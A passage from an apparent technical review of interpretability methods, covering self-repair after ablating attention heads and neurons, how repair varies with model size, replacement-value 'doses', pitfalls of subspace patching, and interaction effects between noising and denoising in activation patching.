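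They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. In places they call this 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the uncapped values were too extreme to average. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

In other studies, normalisation explained less of the self-repair. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors fixed in GPT-2 small, the effect of the IOI backup heads still grew about 80% as much as when the divisors could change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair reflects a fixed coupling already present in the intact model. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited.

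This final division matters even less for a yes-or-no outcome. Dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change which of two names scores higher, apart from the effect of a small constant that some models add. The division can make an ablation's effect on the logit difference look smaller, but it barely changes PN.

#### Anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda also traced the erasure in MLP layers to single neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. If ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, the logit falls by only 0.3. They call this "anti-erasure".

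A few neurons can account for a large part of self-repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head, the single most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct contribution on more than 40% of the tokens they examined.

However, the helpful neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer also made small changes that largely cancelled out. A researcher therefore could not reliably prevent anti-erasure by freezing a fixed list of neurons. Rushing and Nanda decided against giving a single summary figure for anti-erasure because slight changes to the experiment could quickly change the result.

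### An equation for the missing loss

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, combine these responses in one equation. They ablate "retrieval heads", which attend to the names in an IOI prompt, starting with those that contribute most to the right one. The loss then divides as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

- H is the output harm, or how far the logit difference falls.
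- D is the deficit, or the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose.
- R is the suppression release, or how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract.
- B is the backup response, or the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- N is the change due to the final normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ablating the ten highest-ranked heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Suppression release accounted for 0.32 and the backup response for 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation. The harm is therefore D − 0.97. For example, if the ten heads together contributed 2 logits, the logit difference would fall by only 1.03, and treating that fall as their contribution would underestimate it by about half.

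Suppression release can restore at most 0.41 logits, because that is how much the copy-suppression heads subtract in the intact model. With ten heads ablated, the release had already reached 78% of that limit. When Gupta and colleagues ablated more heads, most of the repair came from the backup response, which was at least twice as large as the release once 20 or more heads were ablated.

When the largest numbers of heads were removed, the average logit difference stayed above zero, but it would have fallen below zero if the remaining components had not responded. In these cases, self-repair probably keeps some answers right that would otherwise be wrong, which lowers PN for the ablated group.

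The equation balances by definition, because B includes every component not counted elsewhere and N is the remainder. It shows where the loss was made up, but a component's direct contribution to the repair can differ from the effect of preventing its response. Gupta and colleagues tested that effect separately.

Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but still working. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit integers. Engineers do this to make models smaller, but Gupta and colleagues deliberately used poor settings. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

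### Repair in models of different sizes

The Pythia models allow a fairly clean comparison of sizes, because their developers trained them on the same data in the same order. Ablating ten heads removes a different amount in each model, so Gupta and colleagues estimated what happens in each when the deficit is 0.5 logits. For the smallest and largest of six models, their figures work out roughly as follows:

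| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Suppression release | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Backup response and normalisation | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Output harm | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smaller model repairs about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it lost, so it favours the right name slightly more after the ablation than before. In the larger model, about three quarters of the deficit remains after repair.

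One reason is that Pythia-12B has less suppression to release. Its copy-suppression heads subtract 0.2 logits in the intact model, compared with 1.1 in Pythia-410M. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models favour the right name too strongly in their middle layers and correct this later, while larger models need less correction. This excess and the later suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but that does not show that one caused the other. The excess also disappears if the right name is compared with the whole vocabulary instead of the wrong name.

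#### A test on new prompts

Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison at a deficit of about 0.8 logits, on 2,000 prompts that they had not used to choose the heads. The last column gives the share of the deficit repaired:

| Model | D | R | B | N | H | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
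| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and the three larger ones repaired less than half, with a sharp drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Suppression release can't fully explain this drop, because only the smallest model relied on it. The next two had almost none and recovered through other heads.

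Heads in larger models can still compensate for ablation even when the backup response is small. In Pythia-12B, Gupta and colleagues froze the 34 heads that accounted for most of the positive response, so that these heads could not react to the ablation. Harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88. When they also froze the copy-suppression heads, it reached 1.02, more than the original deficit. They suggest that some heads in larger models respond in the opposite direction and partly cancel the repair, but they have not tested this.

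The same experiment on Pythia-1B shows that one form of repair can replace another. A single backup head supplied most of the positive response, yet freezing it raised harm by only 0.10. Freezing the copy-suppression heads as well raised harm by a further 0.94. The copy-suppression heads must therefore have suppressed less when the backup head was frozen, although they had not done so when it could respond. This makes sense because these heads suppress a name that earlier components predict, and the backup head had been restoring that prediction.

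#### OPT, compression and the single task

Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in four of Meta's OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. For a deficit of 0.5 logits, the amount remaining after suppression release grew with model size. In the largest model, it slightly exceeded the original deficit because the suppression heads subtracted more than before. This comparison leaves out the backup response and normalisation, so it does not measure the final harm.

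In a test with 4-bit rounding, larger models generally repaired less of the damage. The unrepaired share rose from 0.41 in the smallest OPT model to 0.98 in the largest, and from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. Pythia-410M repaired all of the damage after ablation but only 45% after this rounding, so the amount of repair depends on how the heads are damaged as well as on the model.

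When Gupta and colleagues instead removed half of all eligible heads, repair declined with model size if they included as many top retrieval heads as possible, but showed no clear trend if they chose the heads at random.

All of these results come from the IOI task, with prompts built from 30 templates. The error bars cover variation between prompts but not between separately trained models of the same size, so they don't show whether the drop after 1.4 billion parameters would recur if someone trained the suite again.

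Larger models are more robust in some respects. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust. This is compatible with the finding of Gupta and colleagues, because they compared models that had lost the same amount, whereas one layer is a smaller part of a deeper model.

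### Layers that correct the layer before

In many models, layers counteract one another even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran models from seven families on about 100,000 tokens of text. They used cosine similarity to compare what each layer adds to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

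In five model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. Each layer therefore tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

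Models learn this behaviour during their main training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, had appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by scaling the earlier layer's contribution up and down. The correction changed almost in proportion. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the similarity became positive in some layers, so the next layer wrote part of what was missing. They connect this to self-repair, but caution that the correction may have a separate cause and that removing a layer puts the model in a state it never normally reaches.

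The next layer also corrects some directions in a layer's output differently from others. It cancels almost all of what is added in some directions and strengthens what is added in others by about half. A component that writes in a cancelled direction resembles the erasure case in McGrath and colleagues' small model. A researcher who looked only at that component's output would overestimate how much of it survives.

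Layer correction cannot explain every case of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, where researchers first described backup heads, or in Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest this may be because both families use dropout.

Corrections of this kind could also make it misleading to remove components one at a time. *Accordion* (2026) tests a model that runs some of its layers twice. Cancelling the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised loss by amounts that add up to 24.65 thousandths of a nat (a unit of loss) per token. Cancelling all three together raised it by only 8.07 thousandths.

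Removing the three layers' updates together did less damage than their separate effects suggested, whereas with the IOI backups, removing the heads together did more. This may be because neighbouring layers still correct for a single layer's update after it is removed, while removing all three also removes those corrections. *Accordion* does not test this explanation, and notes that the figures alone do not identify a compensation mechanism.

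### Total effects and claims of necessity

Self-repair does not make an ablation result wrong. Suppose that the logit difference on a prompt is 0.6, a head contributes 1.0 of it, and other components restore 0.7 when a researcher removes the head:

| What happens to the rest of the network | Logit difference without the head | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to the removal | 0.3 | Right |
| The researcher freezes it | −0.4 | Wrong |

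When the rest of the network can respond to the ablation, the model still answers correctly, so the head was not necessary on this prompt. The two-run count measures this correctly because PN covers everything that would have followed from the head's absence, including the repair. The frozen run, like path patching, shows only that the head contributed to the answer, so a paper has to state whether it reports necessity or contribution.

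The total effect of ablating a component can differ from the component's own contribution, and confusing the two leads to mistakes. In the example, removing the head lowers the logit difference by 0.3, but the head was contributing 1.0. Rushing and Nanda think this matters less for finding circuits, because a few components are far more important than the rest and will usually stand out even after partial repair. This argument fails when repair is complete, as in Pythia-410M, where ablating retrieval heads that contributed 0.5 logits slightly raised the average logit difference. A search that kept only components whose ablation lowered the logit difference would have discarded that group.

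Self-repair can also distort comparisons between model sizes. A researcher who ablated retrieval heads in Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B might conclude that only the larger model uses them, even if the heads contributed equally in both and the smaller model compensated for their loss. For the same reason, removing or compressing a group of heads may be safe in a small model but harm performance in a large one.

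However, even the larger model may lose few correct answers. The average logit difference in Pythia-12B is 4.32 and falls by only 0.38 when the deficit is 0.5. Gupta and colleagues report these averages but not how many answers changed, so PN for the retrieval heads could be close to zero at both sizes.

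## Neurons in a true-or-false task and the choice of replacement value

How much a network repairs itself also depends on the value that replaces the missing activation. The consistency assumption requires "without the neuron" to describe one treatment, but zero, mean and resample ablation set the neuron to different values. Ahmad and colleagues put these values on a common scale and measured how the response of the rest of the network varies along it.

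### The neurons that carry the verdict

Four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, for example by naming a different city. The outcome was the verdict margin, the average logit of words like "true" minus the average logit of words like "false". The sign is reversed for false statements, so a positive margin always favours the right answer. The experiment used only the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, between 478 and 598 per model.

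In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried much of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They gave the core the value it takes on the partner statement and measured how far the margins fell, adding the margins for the two statements in each pair:

| Model | Core neurons | Margin before | Margin after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
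| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

A single neuron in Llama, out of more than 14,000 in its layer, therefore accounts for half of the margin. But in all four models the average margin still favours the right answer after the swap, so these figures do not show that the core was necessary for the verdict.

### The dose scale

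Ahmad and colleagues describe any replacement value as a dose. For a given statement, the scale has three fixed points:

- **+1** is the value the neuron takes on this statement.
- **0** is the midpoint between that value and its value on the partner statement.
- **−1** is its value on the partner statement.

In between and beyond, the scale is linear:

dose = (replacement − midpoint) / (own value − midpoint)

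Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2 on the true statement. On the false one, it gives a dose of (0 − 4)/(2 − 4) = +2, which moves the activation further below the midpoint. If the average over a balanced set of statements is 4, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on both.

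Suppose also that the margin for the right answer is 1 + 2 × dose. The model then gets both statements right when the neuron is left alone, and the necessity of the neuron depends on the replacement:

| Replacement | Dose on true statement | Margin | Dose on false statement | Margin | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 3 | +1 | 3 | |
| Zero | −2 | −3 | +2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
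| Partner's value | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A researcher using zero ablation would conclude that the neuron was necessary for the verdict on the true statement, while one using mean ablation would conclude that it was not. Neither is wrong, because they tested different treatments.

Ahmad and colleagues found that ordinary ablations of the core neurons produce scattered doses. Replacing a neuron's value with zero is neutral only if its midpoint is zero, which is rare for neurons specialised in a task. Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 when the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements. If three quarters of the set were true, the average would be +0.5 on true statements and −0.5 on false ones. Even with a balanced set, doses on individual statements reached 5.1 in magnitude.

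Resample ablation gives a dose near +1 or near −1, with roughly equal chances. The dose is near +1 when the donor statement is of the same kind as the original, so almost nothing changes, and near −1 when it is of the opposite kind. In the example, a donor from the same pair would always change one of the two verdicts, but which one would depend on the draw.

The scale measures every replacement against the gap between the neuron's activations on the two statements, so a small gap makes a modest change look extreme. If the activation were 5 on one statement and 4.5 on its partner, replacing the 5 with 4 would count as a dose of −3, although the activation had moved by only 1. Some of the largest doses under mean ablation come from pairs with small gaps.

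The same problem affects attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues measured the dose of mean ablation for two name mover heads in GPT-2 small, L9H6 and L9H9. The median dose was close to 0 for both heads, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9.

### Comparisons of replacement values in other studies

The choice of replacement value matters most when a researcher replaces a large part of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) kept only the components of a proposed circuit and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacement values were zero and in 3% when they came from another input. Oskin explains that zeros also delete the components that push against the predicted word, so the word's score can exceed its score in the intact model. The higher rate with zeros is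 therefore weak evidence about the circuit.

Zeros and averages can give much more similar results when only a few components are removed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B, and performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages, a difference within the variation between repeated samples. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer was the most important group for recalling facts under both methods, although the effect sizes differed. Gong and colleagues report that their ranking of backup heads was stable under four kinds of replacement. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time was less stable, with an AUC of 0.60 for zeros and 0.75 for averages.

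These comparisons use averages or rankings, so they support using either method to find important components but do not establish consistency.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives a reason to expect different results from zero and mean ablation. A head's output has an average part, which is the same for every prompt, and a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. If later layers rely on the average part, the head could therefore be necessary under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. Researchers can also replace the output with the constant that keeps the model's loss as low as possible, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists as "optimal ablation".

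The right replacement value depends on the question. An engineer who wants to delete a neuron to save memory needs to know what happens when it is set to zero. Setting it to the midpoint shows the effect of removing its information about whether the statement is true, and setting it to the partner's value shows the effect of making that information wrong.

### A straight-line response

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how other parts of the model respond as the dose changes. They selected parts whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong". Of these, 81 come after a core neuron and so can react to it. Most of the 81 are single MLP neurons, and the rest are directions within attention heads or MLP layers. A direction is a fixed pattern of output that can be strong or weak.

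To measure what one of these parts contributes, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. They repeated this with the core held at different doses, applying the same dose to the core when they ran the partner statement. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. Within the natural range, from −1 to +1, the contribution E roughly follows a straight line, which they call the affine law:

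E(dose) = own + gain × dose

"Own" is a part's contribution when the core is at its midpoint, and "gain" is how much that contribution changes per unit of dose. A part with a negative gain is a *counterweight* because it moves against the core, and one with a positive gain is a *relay* because it passes on part of the core's signal.

A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral shows how a counterweight behaves. On true statements, its own contribution and its gain are both about −0.40:

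| Dose on the core | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

In the intact model, this neuron lowers the margin for the right answer by about 0.8. When the core takes its partner's value, the neuron no longer lowers the margin, which offsets 0.8 of the damage. At a dose of 0, it would offset only 0.4. The replacement value therefore determines the amount of repair as well as damage.

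Sixty-eight of the 81 parts had a gain reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had gains that could not be told apart from zero, and six narrowly missed the cut-off. The proportion of counterweights applies only to this selection. The test checks whether the gain is zero, not whether the response is linear.

#### Predictions at new doses

They fitted each line to measurements at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the new measurements (R-squared), depending on the model. This accuracy required separate "own" values for true and false statements. With a single value for both, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using each part's average.

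The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted the responses to them fairly well. Curves through the three original points fitted the new measurements with about a sixth of the squared error of the straight lines. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test shows a smooth and nearly straight response, not that a straight line is the best description. Beyond a dose of −1, the response usually levels off and the line no longer applies.

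#### The link to the weights

If the gain is a fixed property of the network, it should be at least partly reflected in the weights. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream and responds to certain other patterns there. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the pattern the core adds matches the patterns each later part responds to. Parts with a closer match tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models.

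The match does not distinguish counterweights from relays. It also correlates about as strongly with a part's contribution in the intact model as with the gain. A researcher could use it to choose parts to test, but would still need an experiment to find out what they do.

#### The IOI circuit

GPT-2 small gave a similar result on the IOI task, with two of the name movers as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit are in layers after the core, so they can respond to it. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had a gain of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest.

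The contribution of the other negative name mover, L11H10, fell and then rose as the dose changed. Its response became nearly linear when Ahmad and colleagues added L10H7 to the core, which stopped L10H7 from responding freely (R-squared rose from 0.41 to 0.97). A head's response to a dose can depend on which other heads can respond freely.

### Was the repair already there?

In Ahmad and colleagues' account of self-repair, counterweights oppose the core all the time, and an ablation reduces this opposition by weakening the signal they oppose. They conclude that self-repair does not require the network to detect damage or switch on a spare part. This account generalizes the explanation for copy-suppression heads and erasing neurons.

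Several results support this account. Many counterweights measurably pushed against the correct verdict before any intervention, as the Mistral neuron did. The same parts also responded in the base models, which had not been instruction-tuned. Many responded to a different kind of disturbance as well, a small change trained to reverse the model's verdicts.

But a component can have a negative gain without opposing anything in the intact model. In the OR-gate formula behind conditional co-ablation, a dormant backup contributes (1 − *s*) × *w*, where *s* is the strength of the primary set's signal. This contribution is zero in the intact model and rises linearly as the signal weakens, so such a backup would have a negative gain and count as a counterweight.

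One Mistral counterweight, a neuron in layer 24, has a fitted own contribution of +0.095 and a gain of −0.093, so its predicted contribution is almost exactly zero in the intact model and about +0.19 when the core takes its partner's value. Another, a direction in an attention head in layer 22, supports the right verdict by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.39 after the core is replaced. The IOI backup heads, taken together, also pushed towards the right name in the intact model.

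The evidence therefore supports the claim that the *response* to the core is already built into the network and is gradual, which is weaker than the claim that existing opposition is released. It still counts against a backup that stays silent until the signal falls below some threshold and then switches on. Ahmad and colleagues found no clear cases of such a backup among the parts they tested, but they say their work does not rule it out elsewhere.

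Their selection could also have missed such parts, because they chose candidates by which words each one's weights promote or suppress. A backup that redirects attention need not promote any word related to truth. The evidence comes from one main task, with the verdict read from a single token, and a small test on IOI.

The natural range also matters for some of the most striking results, in which counterweights change from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. In Qwen, one neuron's contribution on true statements went from −2.86 to +2.93, but only at a dose of −3, which pushes the core well past its value on the partner statement. At −1, the neuron still opposed the verdict. Across the four models, only 21 of the 53 sign changes that the researchers could locate fell within the natural range, and 13 of those were in Llama, where the contributions are small.

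### Patching one direction within a component

Consistency is harder to check when a researcher replaces only part of a component's activation. An MLP layer's activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and a concept may correspond to a direction across many of them rather than one neuron. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. The rest of the activation keeps its original value.

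Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed by opening a path that the network does not normally use. They explain this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

| Hidden unit | Normal value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (disconnected) | *x* | 0 |
| 2 (dormant) | 0 | 2 |
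| 3 (does the work) | *x* | 1 |

Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher wants the output for an input of 5. Patching unit 3 produces that output, as expected. Patching unit 1 alone doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on it. Patching unit 2 alone doesn't change it either, because unit 2's value is 0 for both inputs.

Suppose the researcher patches along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The two inputs differ along this direction because unit 1 differs, and the patch spreads that difference over both units. The hidden values become 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the intended answer by setting unit 2 to a value it never takes on any input, while leaving unit 3, which normally determines the output, unchanged.

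They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. On IOI, they used DAS to look for a direction in MLP layer 8 that tracks which name comes first, although this layer contributes very little to the task. The table shows how far different patches moved the logit difference towards the wrong name, where 100% would bring it to zero:

| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
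| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction in it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the part of the direction that has no influence on the layer's output eliminated most of that effect. The effect of a direction that the model really used should not depend on that part. By comparison, patching a direction in the residual stream after the same layer reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and still by 127.5% after a similar correction.

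Scoring answers as right or wrong would have hidden most of this, because the misleading MLP patch changed only 4.2% of the model's predictions.

The interpretation is disputed. Makelov and colleagues point out that a different choice of axes would swap the roles of the "working" and "misleading" directions in the three-unit network. They argue that this is less plausible in a real transformer, where it would mean mixing activations from different components. One can equally say that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them.

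Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that other researchers reject the dormant-path explanation and offer a more general account of why a part can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts shift the answer in the opposite direction. If we apply this roughly to the figures above, the rest of the MLP layer would have to shift the answer by about 55 percentage points in the opposite direction.

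They trace most of the excess to the way DAS is trained. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, so it favours directions that leave out whatever counteracts the effect. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, a direction learned just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the effect of the full replacement, instead of maximising its own, removed most of the excess.

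A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect with that of patching the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training.

### States the network never reaches

Patching an entire neuron with a natural value can also create an unnatural state, because the other neurons keep the values they had on the original prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two activations whose natural combinations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), which both lie on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1). This point lies outside the circle, although each number is natural by itself.

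A dose in the natural range, between −1 and +1, keeps a core neuron between two values that it takes on real statements, but the layer as a whole may still be in a state that no statement would produce.

Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including DAS, all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift can undermine a claim about the output only if it changes what later layers compute.

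An intervention can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, a small network assigns an input to class A when any of three hidden units is active. Natural members of class A activate only the first or second unit, and members of class B activate none. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes to a member of class B, which should make the network answer "A". For one of the two kinds of B, it does, but only because the third unit becomes active, which never happens on a natural input. If the researcher looked only at the answer, they would wrongly think they had found how the network recognises class A.

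The patched network may also behave normally on the prompts tested but fail on others. In an extended version of the example, the same patch produces class A in one context and an unrelated class C in another, even though the change in context would not have produced C without the patch.

These problems do not affect PN for a stated replacement value, but they could undermine the claim that a neuron normally carries a concept, because that claim assumes the altered network computed its answer in its usual way. Grant and colleagues suggest checking for units that become active only in the patched run and repeating the patch in different contexts.

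Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same intended meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the success rate of the patches. In a synthetic task, the penalty cut the distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training. A smaller distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden path but does not eliminate it. They have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

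## Interaction effects in activation patching

Researchers who describe what one attention head does usually assume that its effect doesn't depend on the state of the other components. They can test this no-interference assumption with activation patching by measuring the head's effect twice, once while the rest of the network processes a clean prompt and once while it processes a corrupted one. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for every attention head in models from four families. The two measurements often differ, by a factor of almost nine for one of the IOI name movers in GPT-2 small.

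### Four runs of the same model

Take a clean IOI prompt whose right answer is "Mary", and a corrupted prompt with the same wording but three unrelated names. The component under test can have its value from either prompt, and so can everything else, which gives four runs:

| The rest of the network runs on | Component's value from the clean prompt | Component's value from the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
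| The clean prompt | Y_clean | Y_noised |
| The corrupted prompt | Y_denoised | Y_corrupted |

In every run, Y is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", even when the prompt mentions neither. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the damage from noising:

NIE = Y_clean − Y_noised

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from denoising:

PIE = Y_denoised − Y_corrupted

The interaction effect (INT) is the difference between them:

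INT = NIE − PIE = Y_clean − Y_noised − Y_denoised + Y_corrupted

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. If the four runs gave 4.0 (clean), 3.5 (noised), 1.0 (denoised) and −1.0 (corrupted), NIE would be 0.5, PIE would be 2.0 and INT would be −1.5. The identity holds by definition, so no experiment could contradict it, but experiments can measure INT. If INT is not zero, the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, so the no-interference assumption is false.

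Statisticians use these names inconsistently. Pearl originally used NIE for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE, so readers have to check which prompt the rest of the network was processing.

For a yes-or-no outcome, NIE is 1 on a prompt where the component was necessary for the right answer, given that replacement value, and −1 where the component caused a wrong answer. The average NIE therefore equals PNS only under monotonicity. A PIE of 1 means the component's clean value was enough to correct the answer with everything else still corrupted, whereas PS concerns restoring a component to an otherwise intact network.

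### OR gates and AND gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why noising and denoising can give different results with two imaginary circuits. Components A and B are both on (1) in the clean run and both off (0) in the corrupted run. The OR circuit outputs 1 if either is on, and the AND circuit outputs 1 only if both are. The table gives the results of patching A, with a circuit that simply adds A and B for comparison:

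| Circuit | Y_clean | Y_noised | Y_denoised | Y_corrupted | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the earlier OR gate of two heads, noising one head at a time finds neither, but denoising one at a time finds both. In an AND circuit with components A and B, denoising A alone changes nothing because B is still off, and only noising finds both.

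Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a made-up model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Noising the head breaks the completion. But if the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone does not help, because "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron does, because its clean value reflects both words.

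*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the comparison between noising and denoising to sort the connections in a circuit. It assigns a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an adder if both do. Measurements on real heads, described below, do not always fit these types.

### A bypass around every component

Later layers receive a head's output added to what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream and to the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the routes that carry these other terms the head's bypass. Noising changes the head's output but leaves the bypass clean. Because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum, the effect of changing the head can depend on what the bypass carries.

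Denoising keeps the bypass at its corrupted values, so any change in the output must come through the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that PIE is therefore a path-specific effect, the effect of a cause along chosen paths only. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the conditions under which experiments can determine such an effect.

Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and both the illness and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. For the direct route from pneumonia to survival, each patient's pneumonia status must be what it would be with AZT, but for the route through antibiotics, the same patient's status must be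 what it would be without AZT. Statisticians call pneumonia a "recanting witness" because its value differs between the two routes, like the story of a witness who changes their account. Avin and colleagues prove that when such a variable exists, even data from every possible experiment do not determine a single value for the effect.

The residual stream just before a head is a recanting witness, like the pneumonia. To isolate the head's effect, the stream would have to carry clean information into the head and corrupted information past it. No prompt produces that combination, but a researcher can create it by saving the head's output from the clean run and inserting it into the corrupted run. The recanting witness is therefore a reason to expect NIE and PIE to differ in a transformer, but not to think that either is unidentifiable.

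Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2025), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, extend Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) to ask whether an exposure caused an outcome through a particular intermediate event, such as heart inflammation after a vaccination. To estimate this from ordinary data, they assume monotonicity and that a person's intermediate events are independent of their potential outcomes, given the person's recorded characteristics. They call the independence assumption "unenforceable even in a randomized experiment", because nobody can be both exposed and unexposed. For a frozen network, the state they cannot observe corresponds to the noised run, which a researcher can perform. The researcher can take the clean prompts that the model answers correctly and count how often the noised and corrupted runs both give wrong answers.

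### Name mover L9H9

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, using corrupted prompts with unrelated names. Their averages for five heads from the published circuit, in logits, are:
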